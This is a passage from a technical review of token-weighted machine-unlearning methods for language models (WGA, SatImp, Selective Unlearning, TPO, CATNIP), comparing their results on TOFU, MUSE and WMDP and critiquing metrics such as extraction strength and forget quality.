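All three token-weighted methods beat NPO on extraction strength for both the forget and retain sets. The same was true with Phi-1.5, a smaller model, where WGA scored 0.30 on the retain set and NPO scored 0.09. Wang, Zhou and colleagues recommend WGA as the default because it has only one parameter to tune.

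Comparisons like this are usually difficult because one method forgets more and another retains more. Wang, Han and colleagues, who introduced extraction strength (ES) to unlearning, proposed a calibration that blends the weights of the unlearned model with those of the original, using the blend that just restores performance on the retain set to an agreed level. Methods can then be compared on forgetting alone. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used this calibration to tune their methods, and the tuning runs are in some ways more informative than the main table. With ES on the retain set held at 0.75 or a little above, the best setting of NPO left an ES of 0.50 on the forget set, while TNPO left 0.05 and WGA left 0.00.

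Part of that advantage disappears when the test uses rephrased answers. The original model's ES on rephrased forget answers was 0.41. After calibration for these answers, the best settings left 0.37 with NPO, 0.14 with WGA and 0.08 with TNPO. The token-weighted methods still did better than NPO, but WGA, which had removed the exact wording, left about a third of the original score. This fits the finding that penalising one wording can leave paraphrases in place.

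### Erasing a text or matching a retrained model

The ranking by forget quality is largely the reverse. NPO scores best at −10.0, followed by gradient ascent and then WGA. TNPO has the same score as the model before unlearning. Wang, Zhou and colleagues call the 5% task with Llama-2-7B an abnormal case, but NPO also beats all three new methods on the 10% task with that model. With Phi-1.5, the new methods win on both tasks.

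On the 5% task, the test clearly distinguishes every one of these Llama-2-7B models from a retrained one, so the ranking only compares models that failed. The usual p-value threshold of 0.05 is −3.0 in natural logarithms, and NPO's score of −10.0 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00005.

TNPO did change the model despite its forget-quality score, since the ES on the forget set fell from 0.77 to 0.02. The score comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which ignores the direction of the gap between the two models' truth ratios. A model that gives the true answers far too little probability compared with a retrained model can therefore get the same p-value as the original model, which gives them too much. The result for SatImp, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, supports this reading. On the same task its forget quality was $2\times10^{-17}$, worse than the original model's $10^{-14}$,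 although its ES on the forget set was 0.003. The SatImp model probably gives the true answers much less probability than the retrained model does.

Whether that is a fault depends on the aim of unlearning. The classical aim, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues call influence removal, is for the model to behave as if it had never seen the text. They instead pursue full removal, which means erasing the targeted knowledge as far as possible. They expected the two aims to agree in practice and left the conflicting results as an open question about both the metrics and the goal. Yang and colleagues are less cautious, calling forget quality a less meaningful metric and describing a low score combined with a low ES as a sign that the model has exceeded the gold standard.

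Full removal is arguably the right goal when the target is dangerous. Someone who wants a model to know nothing about making a pathogen has no reason to care how a retrained model would rank five wrong answers. The retrained model is also unavailable outside benchmarks, which is why Wang, Han and colleagues excluded metrics that need one.

For privacy the case is weaker, because erasing too much can itself reveal what someone deleted. MUSE scores this by measuring how well an attacker can tell deleted texts from similar texts that the model never saw, compared with the same attack on a retrained model. Zero is ideal, and a large positive value means over-forgetting. In Yang and colleagues' test on BBC news, with a retain term, WGA scored 97.5 and SatImp 50.5. SimNPO scored −99.4, which is just as bad in the other direction. Yang and colleagues had chosen the training checkpoints mainly by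 this score.

Extraction strength has a related weakness near zero. Under Yüce and colleagues' definition, a score of 0 means that the model cannot predict even the last token when given all the others. TOFU answers end with a full stop, so a model that retains none of a 50-token answer's content but can still predict the full stop scores 1/50, or 0.02. A retrained model could presumably do the same. An average of 0.005, like WGA's in the table above, therefore suggests that the model fails to predict the final full stop in most answers, and the metric counts this damage to a structural token as better forgetting.

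The evidence that ES detects remaining knowledge is nevertheless good, and some of it comes from outside the group that promoted the metric. Dorna and colleagues found ES the most reliable metric overall. The truth ratio, from which TOFU computes forget quality, was better at separating models trained with and without the forget set, but it was less robust and came third. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) repeated the comparison with 20 metrics and gave ES 0.875 out of 1, behind its own new metric, which examines the model's internal activations. These tests show that a high ES is a reliable sign of remaining knowledge, but they don't show that a score of 0.00 is better than 0.02.

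### Hand-made labels against confidence

Yang and colleagues asked whether saturation weighting or importance weighting explains the success of token weights. Importance weighting gives more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning, regardless of their probability.

To test importance directly, the team labelled the tokens of TOFU by hand as important or unimportant. Four members reviewed each example, and a label counted as accurate if at least half agreed. By default, important tokens get a weight of 0.7 and the rest 0.3, fixed throughout training. For saturation, the team used $p/(p+\tau)$ with $\tau=1$, a formula adapted from research on detecting a model's training data.

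The direct comparison, on the 1% task without a retain term, is inconclusive. With Llama-2-7B, importance weights gave an ES of 0.41 on the retain set and 0.09 on the forget set. Saturation weights gave 0.39 and 0.06, and plain gradient ascent gave 0.40 and 0.06. Multiplying the two kinds of weight gave 0.43 and 0.06. Here importance weights preserved more of the retain set than saturation weights did but removed less of the forget set, the reverse of the general pattern Yang and colleagues report.

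Their fuller results are clearer. They vary the weight on the labelled tokens from 0 to 1. The table gives ES on the retain set, then on the forget set, for Llama-2-7B with a retain term. The last row uses the weight $p$, which is WGA with $\alpha=1$.

| Where the penalty falls | 1% task | 5% task | 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only unimportant tokens | 0.49 / 0.12 | 0.31 / 0.00 | 0.21 / 0.00 |
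| All tokens equally | 0.53 / 0.14 | 0.36 / 0.00 | 0.26 / 0.00 |
| Only important tokens | 0.62 / 0.14 | 0.35 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.00 |
| All tokens, weighted by $p$ | 0.76 / 0.05 | 0.66 / 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.00 |

Penalising only the important tokens usually protects the retain set somewhat better than penalising every token. On these tasks, saturation alone, which stops the penalty once the model has forgotten the text, protects it far better and needs no labels. Selecting tokens probably helped less because the labelled tokens still went through gradient ascent, which continues after the model has forgotten them, and the resulting damage spreads to other text.

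The penalty in the first row exempted every important token, yet it still brought the ES on the forget set to zero on the 5% and 10% tasks. Because ES requires an exact match, it is weak evidence of whether a method has penalised the right tokens.

Labels helped a little when combined with a loss that saturates. With NPO and a retain term on the 5% task, equal weights gave scores of 0.68 on the retain set and 0.20 on the forget set. Weights of 0.8 for the important tokens and 0.2 for the rest gave 0.69 and 0.16. Weights of 1 and 0 raised the retain score to 0.72, but the forget score was also higher, at 0.22.

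To replace tedious hand labelling, Yang and colleagues ranked the tokens of each answer by probability throughout training and found that the important ones tended to be less likely. They therefore proposed $(1-p)^\beta$, where $p$ is the token's probability, as a simple importance weight. They also proposed $p^\beta$, the weight used in WGA, as a simple saturation weight. The training itself may partly explain why important tokens were less likely, because extra weight on a token makes it unlikely sooner.

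The formula explains why the substitute works poorly. A memorised name with probability 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01 at $\beta=1$ and $10^{-10}$ at $\beta=5$, so the method leaves it almost unchanged. Once the name becomes unlikely, the weight approaches 1 and the method turns into gradient ascent. On the 1% task with $\beta=5$, the model kept 0.73 of the retain set but also 0.56 of the forget set. On the 5% task with $\beta=1$, it forgot the entire forget set but kept only 0.31 of the retain set. In 2026, experiments with better labels examined how well saturation weights themselves pick out forget-specific tokens.

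### Soft and hard weights, from token to batch

The exponent $\beta$ in $p^\beta$ controls how sharply the weights differ between tokens. On the 1% task, raising it from 0.01 to 1 increased the ES on the retain set from 0.44 to 0.76, while the ES on the forget set stayed at about 0.05. Raising it to 5 increased the retain ES to 0.82, but the forget ES also rose, to 0.10. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model forgets too little when the weights are very sharp and loses too much of what it should retain when they are nearly uniform.

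They also tried hard weights, which are 1 for a chosen fraction of an answer's tokens and 0 for the rest. On the 5% task with a retain term:

- Penalising the least likely fifth of the tokens kept 0.44 of the retain set and none of the forget set.
- Penalising a random tenth also removed the forget set completely but kept only 0.26.
- Penalising the most likely half hardly changed the forget set, which stayed at 0.71.

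Gradient ascent hardly pushes the tokens the model is certain of, so selecting only those leaves almost no penalty. This explains the last result, which is otherwise surprising for a method that resembles saturation. Soft weights of $p$ did better than any of these, with 0.66 and 0.00. A soft weight changes a token's share of the penalty gradually instead of making it jump at a hard cut-off.

Finally, Yang and colleagues varied the granularity of the weights. They computed the weight $p^\beta$ for each token and then averaged it over groups of tokens with similar weights, whole answers, or whole training batches. These are the results for $\beta=0.5$ on the 5% task, again with Llama-2-7B and a retain term.

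| One weight for each | ES, retain set | ES, forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Answer | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Group of tokens | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Token | 0.59 | 0.00 |

This is the cleanest evidence that the unit of weighting matters, because every row uses the same formula. Per-token weights don't improve retention at every setting, though. On the 10% task with $\beta=0.7$, one weight per answer kept 0.73 of the retain set and one per token kept 0.66. But the per-answer weight also left 0.18 of the forget set, while per-token weights left almost none.

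Without a retain term, the advantage shifts to answer-level weights. On the 5% task with $\beta=0.7$, they preserved a little performance on the retain set (0.18), while token-level weights preserved none. Yang and colleagues regard this as a general drawback of token-level weights. The 20-token example suggests why. When one name has become very unlikely, a weight shared by the whole answer can fall and protect the other 19 tokens. With separate weights, each of those tokens is fully penalized until it becomes unlikely too. A retain term is then needed to restore the ordinary English that the forget term damages.

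### SatImp

Yang and colleagues combined their two simple weights into one, which they call SatImp:

$$w_k=p_k^{\beta_1}\,(1-p_k)^{\beta_2}.$$

The weight is small for very likely and very unlikely tokens and largest in between. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives $\beta_1/p=\beta_2/(1-p)$, so the peak is at $p=\beta_1/(\beta_1+\beta_2)$. The values used were $\beta_1=5$ and $\beta_2=1$, which put the peak at $p=5/6$, where the weight is 0.067. The weight is 0.0095 at $p=0.99$ and about 0.00001 at $p=0.1$.

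The push on the logit has another factor of $1-p$, so it peaks at $p = 5/7$ and is about 160 times weaker than that at $p = 0.99$. A structural token the model is certain of therefore gets very little of the penalty at first, which is an improvement on WGA, but a thoroughly memorised name gets equally little. SatImp still uses only the token's probability, and it favours tokens the model is uncertain about, though uncertainty is only loosely related to importance.

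On TOFU, SatImp retains slightly more than WGA, but it forgets slightly less on the two larger tasks. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B with a cross-entropy retain term and lists ES on the retain set first.

| Method | 1% task | 5% task | 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.67 / 0.11 | 0.58 / 0.11 | 0.64 / 0.10 |
| WGA | 0.76 / 0.05 | 0.66 / 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.00 |
| SatImp | 0.80 / 0.06 | 0.69 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.01 |

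Changing WGA's exponent can produce some of the same gain. In the sweep over $\beta$, the weight $p^2$ reached 0.80 and 0.07 on the 1% task, so the factor $(1-p)$ adds little on that task.

The more important comparison is with the earlier paper. On the same 5% split with the same base model, Wang, Zhou and colleagues had measured an ES for NPO of 0.17 on retained data and 0.08 on forgotten data, where Yang and colleagues measured 0.58 and 0.11. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used a KL retain term and $\beta=0.5$. Yang and colleagues used cross-entropy, searched for $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.2, and tuned the weight of the retain term for NPO as well. Token weights roughly tripled retention over the weaker baseline, while WGA's gain over the stronger one is 0.09. The improvement in forgetting is more stable across the two papers, but it lies in the range near zero where ES is hard to interpret.

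On WMDP, the benchmark for hazardous knowledge, Yang and colleagues first ran every method without a retain term. Random guessing would score 0.25 on both tests.

| Method | Biosecurity, no retain term | MMLU, no retain term | Biosecurity, retain term | MMLU, retain term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.646 | 0.585 | 0.646 | 0.585 |
| NPO | 0.526 | 0.561 | 0.265 | 0.443 |
| WGA | 0.247 | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.481 |
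| SatImp | 0.247 | 0.320 | 0.260 | 0.539 |
| RMU | 0.248 | 0.319 | 0.349 | 0.552 |

In the first two columns, SatImp reduced biosecurity accuracy to chance, but general knowledge also fell from 0.585 to 0.320, most of the way to chance. Yang and colleagues describe this unlearning as exceptional, but it was not selective. With a retain term, the result is much better, and SatImp has a real lead over WGA and NPO. However, Yang and colleagues take the WMDP retain set from MMLU, so the recovered score may partly reflect training on similar questions.

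NPO had scored well on forget quality in TOFU but barely forgot anything on WMDP, which they count as further evidence that the metric is misleading. But NPO forgot this little only without a retain term. With one, it forgot about as much biosecurity knowledge as SatImp, and its weakness was the loss of general knowledge. They used the TOFU settings on WMDP without adjusting them, and they acknowledge that SatImp, like earlier methods, is sensitive to its parameters.

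### The disagreement over NPO's weights

The two papers also differ on why NPO works. Wang, Zhou and colleagues argued that its weights do more than stop training early, because they are larger for examples that can be unlearned with little harm. Yang and colleagues plotted the weights of NPO and SimNPO against each token's loss during training and found that both methods give large weights to likely tokens and small weights to unlikely ones. They concluded that both methods work by saturation. They said this contradicts the earlier claim, which they summarised as NPO concentrating on key tokens.

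Yang and colleagues are right that the formula cannot single out a key token, because it gives the whole answer one weight. But the evidence in the earlier paper was mostly about whole answers, and the two findings are compatible. After 5 to 15 updates, the answers that still have a weight near 1 are those whose probability has hardly changed. Many of them probably have small gradients, because the model is still certain of their tokens. A small gradient does little harm to the retain set but also contributes little to forgetting, which is the combination that Wang, Zhou and colleagues observed. Saturation alone could produce that pattern, even if the weights had no tendency to pick out the examples or words that matter.

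## Choosing which words to forget, mid-2025

WGA and SatImp set a token's weight from its probability alone, so "of" and "Karachi" get nearly the same weight when the model gives both a probability near 1. Two papers from June 2025 choose which tokens to forget before unlearning begins. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) chooses them by comparing two auxiliary models trained on different parts of the data. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate language model to pick out the secret words.

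### Comparing two assistant models

A forget-specific token is one that a model can predict only after training on the forget set. Selective Unlearning, the method of Wan and colleagues, turns this into a test. It trains one assistant model on the full dataset and another on the retain set, runs both over each forget text, and compares the probabilities they give to the token that actually comes next. With a threshold $\gamma$, the selection rule is

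$$S(y_k)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |p_{\text{full}}(y_k\mid y_{<k})-p_{\text{retain}}(y_k\mid y_{<k})|>\gamma,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If both assistants give "of" a probability of 0.99 after "University", the difference is zero, so the method does not select that word for forgetting. If the first assistant gives "Karachi" 0.95 and the second gives it 0.03, the difference is 0.92. The thresholds were 0.9 on TOFU and 0.8 on the MUSE news articles, so a token qualifies only if one assistant gives it a very high probability and the other a very low one.

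Around each selected token, the method also penalises the two tokens before it and the two after it. In early trials this helped to remove the whole phrase, but it also brings back many structural tokens. Take the words "completed her Bachelor's at the University of Karachi" and suppose the assistants select only "Bachelor's" and "Karachi". Counted in words, the two windows cover all eight. (The printed pseudocode differs slightly. Read literally, it drops the two following tokens again unless the rule selected them too, which would still leave six of the eight.)

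The assistants can be very simple. An n-gram model predicts the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens in its training text. Wan and colleagues used sequences of three tokens on TOFU and five on MUSE. The largest n-gram assistant took up only about 20 megabytes. As an alternative, they fine-tuned assistants based on Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. An n-gram model can suffice because an assistant only has to detect that a sequence of words occurs in the forget set and not elsewhere, which can be done by counting. A large assistant trained only on the retain set is also close to the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary.

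However, selecting words by counts can miss informative words and pick ordinary ones. A three-token model predicts "Karachi" from only the two preceding words, "University of". Many TOFU authors went to a university, so even the full counts would give "Karachi" a modest probability there, and the difference would stay far below 0.9. After a pair of words that occurs only in the forget set, such as an author's name, the retain counts provide little evidence about the next word, so the rule may select an ordinary verb.

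On TOFU, Wan and colleagues got their best result with two large assistants, one trained on the full data and the other only on the forget set. For this pair they reverse the rule and select tokens on which the difference in scores is *below* the threshold, again 0.9. If the scores are probabilities, this would select nearly every token, because both assistants have trained on the forget text and can predict both "of" and "Karachi". Wan and colleagues also mention comparing logits, for which a threshold of 0.9 would be much stricter.

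### What Selective Unlearning preserved

The method applies plain gradient ascent to the selected tokens and trains the model normally on the retain set, so the closest baseline is gradient ascent with the same retain training. The TOFU rows below use word overlap for forgetting and a rescaled truth ratio, where higher is better, for the rest.

| Measure | Original | Gradient ascent + retain | NPO + retain | Selective, n-gram | Selective, large model |
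|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, forget set | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| TOFU, retain set | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| TOFU, real-world facts | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| MUSE, knowledge of forget set | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| MUSE, knowledge of retain set | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Compared with the closest baseline, selecting tokens helped on TOFU's retain set but barely helped on MUSE, where both methods lost nearly two thirds of the knowledge they were meant to preserve. NPO with retain training did as well on TOFU without selecting tokens. On MUSE, it preserved more knowledge, but the model still answered many questions about the articles it was trained to forget.

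Selective Unlearning had a lower truth ratio than the baseline on real-world facts, but probably not because it damaged the model's knowledge. The baseline scored 0.73, far above the original model's 0.55. Unlearning didn't teach the model new facts, so the truth ratio must have risen for some other reason. The selective versions stayed closer to the original model's score.

Wan and colleagues also used MMLU to test the models' general knowledge after unlearning the news articles. The n-gram version scored 0.26, the large-model version 0.19 and the baseline 0.21. They say the n-gram version best preserved utility, but its score is only 0.01 above the 0.25 expected from guessing.

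In the sample answers, both versions wrote fluent, plausible sentences about retained authors. When asked about a forgotten author, the n-gram version repeated the letter S and the large-model version printed codes for Cyrillic letters. Selecting tokens had not changed the loss, which still pushes the selected tokens' probabilities down without limit. A model retrained without the forgotten author would have named the wrong person in good English. Users can also infer from the nonsense which authors have been removed.

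A year later, Yüce and colleagues repeated the comparison on TOFU's 10% task with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. A judge model graded answers to reworded questions, and the table gives the change in score as a percentage of the original model's score.

| Method | Forget-set score removed | Retain-set score lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + retain | 37.8 | 13.0 |
| Selective, n-gram | 55.4 | 15.8 |
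| Selective, large model | 31.3 | 4.1 |

Subtracting the loss from the gain gives 39.7 for the n-gram version, 27.2 for the large-model version and 24.8 for the baseline. Both versions improved the trade-off, but the n-gram version did so by forgetting more, which is not the benefit Wan and colleagues had designed it for. It damaged the retained answers slightly more than gradient ascent on every token did.

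Yüce and colleagues also used the reference labels that Zhou and colleagues had made for TOFU to test how well several methods rank an answer's forget-specific tokens above its other tokens. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Both versions of Selective Unlearning scored between 54 and 63, as did SEUL, the 2024 method of Wang and colleagues that picks out improbable spans. All three tended to mark large parts of an answer, including words unrelated to the forgotten fact.

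### Separating unwanted words from general words

In their Targeted Information Forgetting framework, Zhou and colleagues sort the words of every answer into unwanted words, which carry the private or copyrighted information, and general words. They tried two sorting methods.

The first uses DistilBERT, a small model trained to fill in missing words. It hides each word of the answer in turn and has DistilBERT predict it from the question and the rest of the answer. Words predicted correctly count as general, and the rest as unwanted. DistilBERT was not trained on the forget set, so it is unlikely to predict an invented author's birthplace. SEUL used the probabilities of the target model, which may have memorised the birthplace.

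A word can be hard to guess without being secret. One TOFU question asks where the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the answer is that he "was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait". In Zhou and colleagues' illustration, DistilBERT recovers "was born in" but not his name, so the name counts as unwanted along with the city, even though the question already contains the name.

The second way is to give ChatGPT-4 the question and answer and ask it to list the unwanted words. In the same example, it listed only "Kuwait City, Kuwait" and put the name among the general words. It could take the question into account. ChatGPT's labels also led to a better balance of forgetting and utility on TOFU than DistilBERT's.

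### Why selection was not enough for NPO

Zhou and colleagues used these labels to test how much of the damage from unlearning comes from penalising the wrong words. They ran NPO on TOFU's 5% task for ten passes over the data, and model utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11, a loss of 86%. When they applied NPO only to the words that ChatGPT had marked as unwanted, utility still fell by 74%, to about 0.20.

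The prediction loss on the general words also rose during this second run, although the penalty no longer applied to those words. The penalty still affected them indirectly through the model's shared weights, and this indirect damage was evidently large enough to ruin the model by itself.

Comparing 86% with 74% probably understates the benefit of selection, because restricting NPO to fewer words also keeps the penalty strong for longer. At $\beta=1$, NPO's weight $W$ drops to 0.22 once each of 20 penalised words is 10% less likely. If NPO penalises only three of those words, the same change per word leaves $W$ at 0.84. After the same number of passes, the selective run may therefore have lowered the unwanted words' probabilities much further, with more damage to their surroundings.

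Both runs also seem to have lacked a retain term, since Zhou and colleagues describe adding one only in their MUSE experiments. With a retain term, Fan and colleagues found that NPO lowered utility on the 5% task only from 0.62 to 0.57. The ablation is strong evidence that choosing the right words can't replace a retain term, but it doesn't show how much selection would help when one is used.

### The preservation loss

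Zhou and colleagues' first remedy was to train the model on the general words instead of merely sparing them. Write $G$ for the positions of the general words in an answer. The preservation loss is the ordinary prediction loss at those positions:

$$L_{\text{PL}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\in G}\log p_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})\Big].$$

The loss's gradient raises the logit of a general word in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the word's probability. When "of" has a probability of 0.99, the push is only 0.01. If a penalty on a neighbouring word lowers that probability to 0.7, the push grows to 0.3. The loss therefore has little effect until the word's probability drops, and it acts on the same sentences as the penalty, whereas an ordinary retain term can act only on other texts.

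The preservation loss also makes labelling errors more serious, because the model trains on any secret word mislabelled as general and may learn it better than before. In plain selection, such a word has a weight of zero, so whatever the model had learned about it stays the same.

Adding this loss to selective NPO kept the loss on general words low and stable. Utility still declined, but much more slowly, and forget quality was similar. Zhou and colleagues found high KL divergence between the original and unlearned models on both the forget and retain sets. They concluded that NPO itself was still changing the model too much.

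### A preference loss on logits

They blamed the softmax. A model can make "Karachi" less probable by lowering its logit or by raising the logits of other words, and NPO's gradient does both. Their second remedy replaces log-probabilities with logits. Let $U$ be the set of positions of the unwanted tokens, $m$ their number, $z_k$ the logit of the token at position $k$, and $z_k^{\text{ref}}$ its logit in the reference model. The average drop in these logits is

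$$d=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k\in U}\big(z_k^{\text{ref}}-z_k\big),$$

and the logit preference loss is

$$L_{\text{LPL}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(\beta d)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{-\beta d}\big)\Big].$$

NPO has the same form, with the summed drop in log-probability in place of $d$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{LPL}}}{\partial z_k}=\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{2}{1+e^{\beta d}}\quad\text{for }k\in U,$$

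and zero for the logit of every other vocabulary item at that position. The second factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the logits fall, so the penalty fades as it does in NPO.

The new loss drops the factor $1-p$, so it pushes strongly on a memorised name from the first step. At a probability of 0.99, NPO's push would be 0.01, whereas the new loss, with three unwanted tokens, pushes each by a third. It also redistributes the freed probability differently. In the four-word example, with "Karachi" already down to 0.02, a gradient ascent step raised "Lahore" from 0.70 to 0.81 and cut "Oxford" from 0.20 to 0.14. Lowering only the logit of "Karachi" by 1 leaves "Lahore" at 0.71 and "Oxford" at 0.20. This idealised step has no squeezing effect because the ratios among the alternatives stay fixed.

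A real update changes the model's weights rather than individual logits, so other logits still move. A model could also satisfy this loss without forgetting anything by lowering all its logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax unchanged. The high forget quality on TOFU suggests that this was not the main effect there. Like NPO, the loss uses one fading factor for all the unwanted words in an answer.

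The two remedies together make up Targeted Preference Optimization (TPO):

$$L_{\text{TPO}}=L_{\text{LPL}}+L_{\text{PL}}.$$

In the ablation, TPO changed the model's predictions on both the forget and retain sets less than NPO with the preservation loss did. It kept most of the model's utility and achieved comparable forget quality.

### Results on TOFU and MUSE

Zhou and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU. Adding ChatGPT's labels to older methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, usually raised model utility and left forget quality similar. On the 1% task, the labels also improved forget quality for NPO and SimNPO. These results are better evidence for selection than the ablation because the gain appears with several losses.

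TPO did best on the largest task. With Llama-2-7B, its forget quality was above 0.9 on all three splits, while gradient ascent failed completely at 10% and NPO and SimNPO declined. Zhou and colleagues report TPO's utility as over 85% for the two smaller tasks and 70% for the 10% task. These percentages are presumably relative to the original model's utility, since the original scored only 0.76 in the ablation. For every method, they report the pass with the highest forget quality, which nobody could identify in practice without a retrained model for comparison.

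The MUSE benchmark was harder. A sample from its Harry Potter set runs to about 175,000 words, more than ChatGPT-4o could process at once, so Zhou and colleagues used only DistilBERT's labels. A novel also has no question to show which words matter. Without a retain term, TPO left the model with no measurable knowledge of the retain set for either the news articles or the books, and gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO scored no higher than about 1 out of 100. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the size of the forget sets. The weaker labels may also have contributed, and the preservation loss did not prevent the collapse.

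The next table gives the results with a retain term. The ideal privacy leakage is zero, and a strongly negative value means an attacker can still tell that the model trained on the deleted text.

| Model | Verbatim copying | Knowledge, forget set | Privacy leakage | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: original | 56.3 | 63.7 | −99.8 | 54.6 |
| News: retrained | 19.8 | 31.7 | 0 | 55.3 |
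| News: NPO | 0.0 | 45.0 | 109.6 | 42.4 |
| News: SimNPO | 35.3 | 53.0 | −97.2 | 45.8 |
| News: TPO | 29.4 | 54.7 | −6.1 | 43.7 |
| Books: original | 99.7 | 45.9 | −57.1 | 69.4 |
| Books: retrained | 13.9 | 30.1 | 0 | 69.0 |
| Books: NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | −27.9 | 10.6 |
| Books: SimNPO | 0.0 | 1.6 | −25.8 | 52.7 |
| Books: TPO | 5.2 | 3.8 | −20.7 | 42.1 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise privacy leakage, where TPO scores closest to zero on both tasks. Its other results are less favourable. On the news articles, the TPO model still answers questions about the deleted texts almost as well as the original model, and much better than the retrained one. On the books, SimNPO scores about ten points higher than TPO on retained knowledge.

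The good privacy score on the news may partly come from the attack's method, which averages the log-probabilities of a text's least likely tokens. DistilBERT's rule marks words that are hard to predict, so TPO probably lowers the probabilities of many of the same tokens that the attack measures. The attack could then classify an article as absent from the training data even if the model retains information about the events in it.

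Zhou and colleagues limit their claims to stopping a model from producing particular sequences, as privacy and copyright cases require. They exclude hazardous knowledge of the kind WMDP tests, where the target is a whole body of information.

### Showing the secret to another model

ChatGPT's labels worked better than DistilBERT's but require sending the forget set to another company. This costs little and harms nobody for the 400 answers in TOFU's 10% task, which describe fictional people. For real deletion requests, the cost grows with the amount of text, and long documents may need to be split before a model can label them.

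Outside labels also raise a more awkward privacy problem, since someone who asks a company to delete their medical details would hardly expect it to send them to a second company first. For this reason, Yüce and colleagues argue that outside labels contradict the purpose of unlearning. *Direct Token Optimization* (2025) also compares recent methods, including TPO, by whether they need retain data, an auxiliary model or an outside language-model service.

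A company can avoid the disclosure by running the labelling model on its own machines, as it could with DistilBERT, but this requires more computing or produces worse labels. Selective Unlearning's assistants can also run locally, but any assistant trained on the forget set retains part of the secret. Even a small n-gram model stores which words followed which, so the company has to delete the assistant afterwards.

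Yoon, Kim and Song (2026) argue in *Selective Span-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* that labels from outside may not match how the target model behaves, a problem that would remain even if the labels were free and private. ChatGPT can identify "Cambridge" as answering the question, but it can't determine whether the target model memorised it from the biography or would have guessed it anyway.

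## Token signals from the model's predictions, late 2025 to spring 2026

Between autumn 2025 and May 2026, five papers replaced outside labels with signals from the target model's own predictions. A company can then keep the forget set in-house, and the signal reflects what that particular model has learned. WGA and SatImp had already used the probability of the correct token. The newer methods calibrate that probability differently, also use the probabilities of all the other tokens, or alter the text and measure how much the predictions change.

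### A reference that follows the model

TNPO compares each token's probability with its value in a frozen reference model, so a memorised word and an unfamiliar one start with the same weight. CATNIP, a method from February 2026 that *CALIBURN* presents under its later name, replaces the frozen value with $1-p_k$, where $p_k$ is the token's current probability:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}-\log\Big(1-\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_k}{1-\hat p_k}\Big)\Big)\Big].$$

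The hat means that training treats the denominator as a constant. This adaptive reference is a single number per token rather than a second language model, which cut peak memory by about 12% compared with NPO. Leaving out the division by length, the weight on each token's gradient is

$$w_k=\beta\,\frac{p_k^{\beta}}{p_k^{\beta}+(1-p_k)^{\beta}}.$$

At $\beta=1$, the denominator equals 1, so the weight is $p_k$, as in WGA with $\alpha=1$. With a larger $\beta$, the weight rises more sharply around a probability of 0.5. At $\beta=4$, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of almost 4, one at 0.5 gets 2, and one at 0.1 gets 0.0006.

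*CALIBURN* tests the method on Harry Potter with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, first on the full text of the books and then on only 132 question-answer pairs of about 30 tokens each. None of these runs used a retain term.

| Training text and method | Harry Potter knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 40.0 | 60.5 |
| Full books, NPO | 25.2 | 54.8 |
| Full books, WGA | 2.1 | 50.4 |
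| Full books, CATNIP | 2.3 | 52.2 |
| 132 pairs, CATNIP | 0.7 | 59.1 |
| 132 pairs, CATNIP with a frozen reference | 21.2 | 60.2 |
| 132 pairs, CATNIP with one weight per answer | 35.0 | 60.3 |

With about 4,000 tokens of training text, the method removed slightly more knowledge than it did with the whole series, and the MMLU score fell by one point instead of eight. Training on questions may have helped, because the test also consists of questions. NPO and SimNPO removed much less knowledge with the short pairs than with the books.

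The last two rows show that the method needs both of its parts. A whole answer's probability is usually close to zero, so $1-p$ is close to 1 and has no calibrating effect. The version with a frozen reference has the same weight as TNPO, up to a constant. At $\beta=4$, that weight drops to a third of its initial value once a token's probability has fallen from 0.99 to 0.66, while CATNIP's weight is still above 90% of its maximum. The frozen version may therefore have forgotten less because it stopped earlier, and a smaller $\beta$ might have narrowed the gap.

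*CALIBURN* also lists how the probabilities of 29 hand-picked tokens changed. On average, those of 14 words from the books fell by 57% under CATNIP and 23% under NPO, while those of 15 ordinary words fell by 10% and 7%. CATNIP seems to target words from the books, although its weight is nearly the same for any two confident tokens. The difference probably comes from the factor $1-p$ in the logit gradient. The model gave "Snape" a probability of 0.9975 and "in" 0.9999, so the initial gradient was 25 times larger for "Snape". This factor was not small for ordinary words that the model was less sure of, such as "a", which started at 0.30 and lost half its probability.

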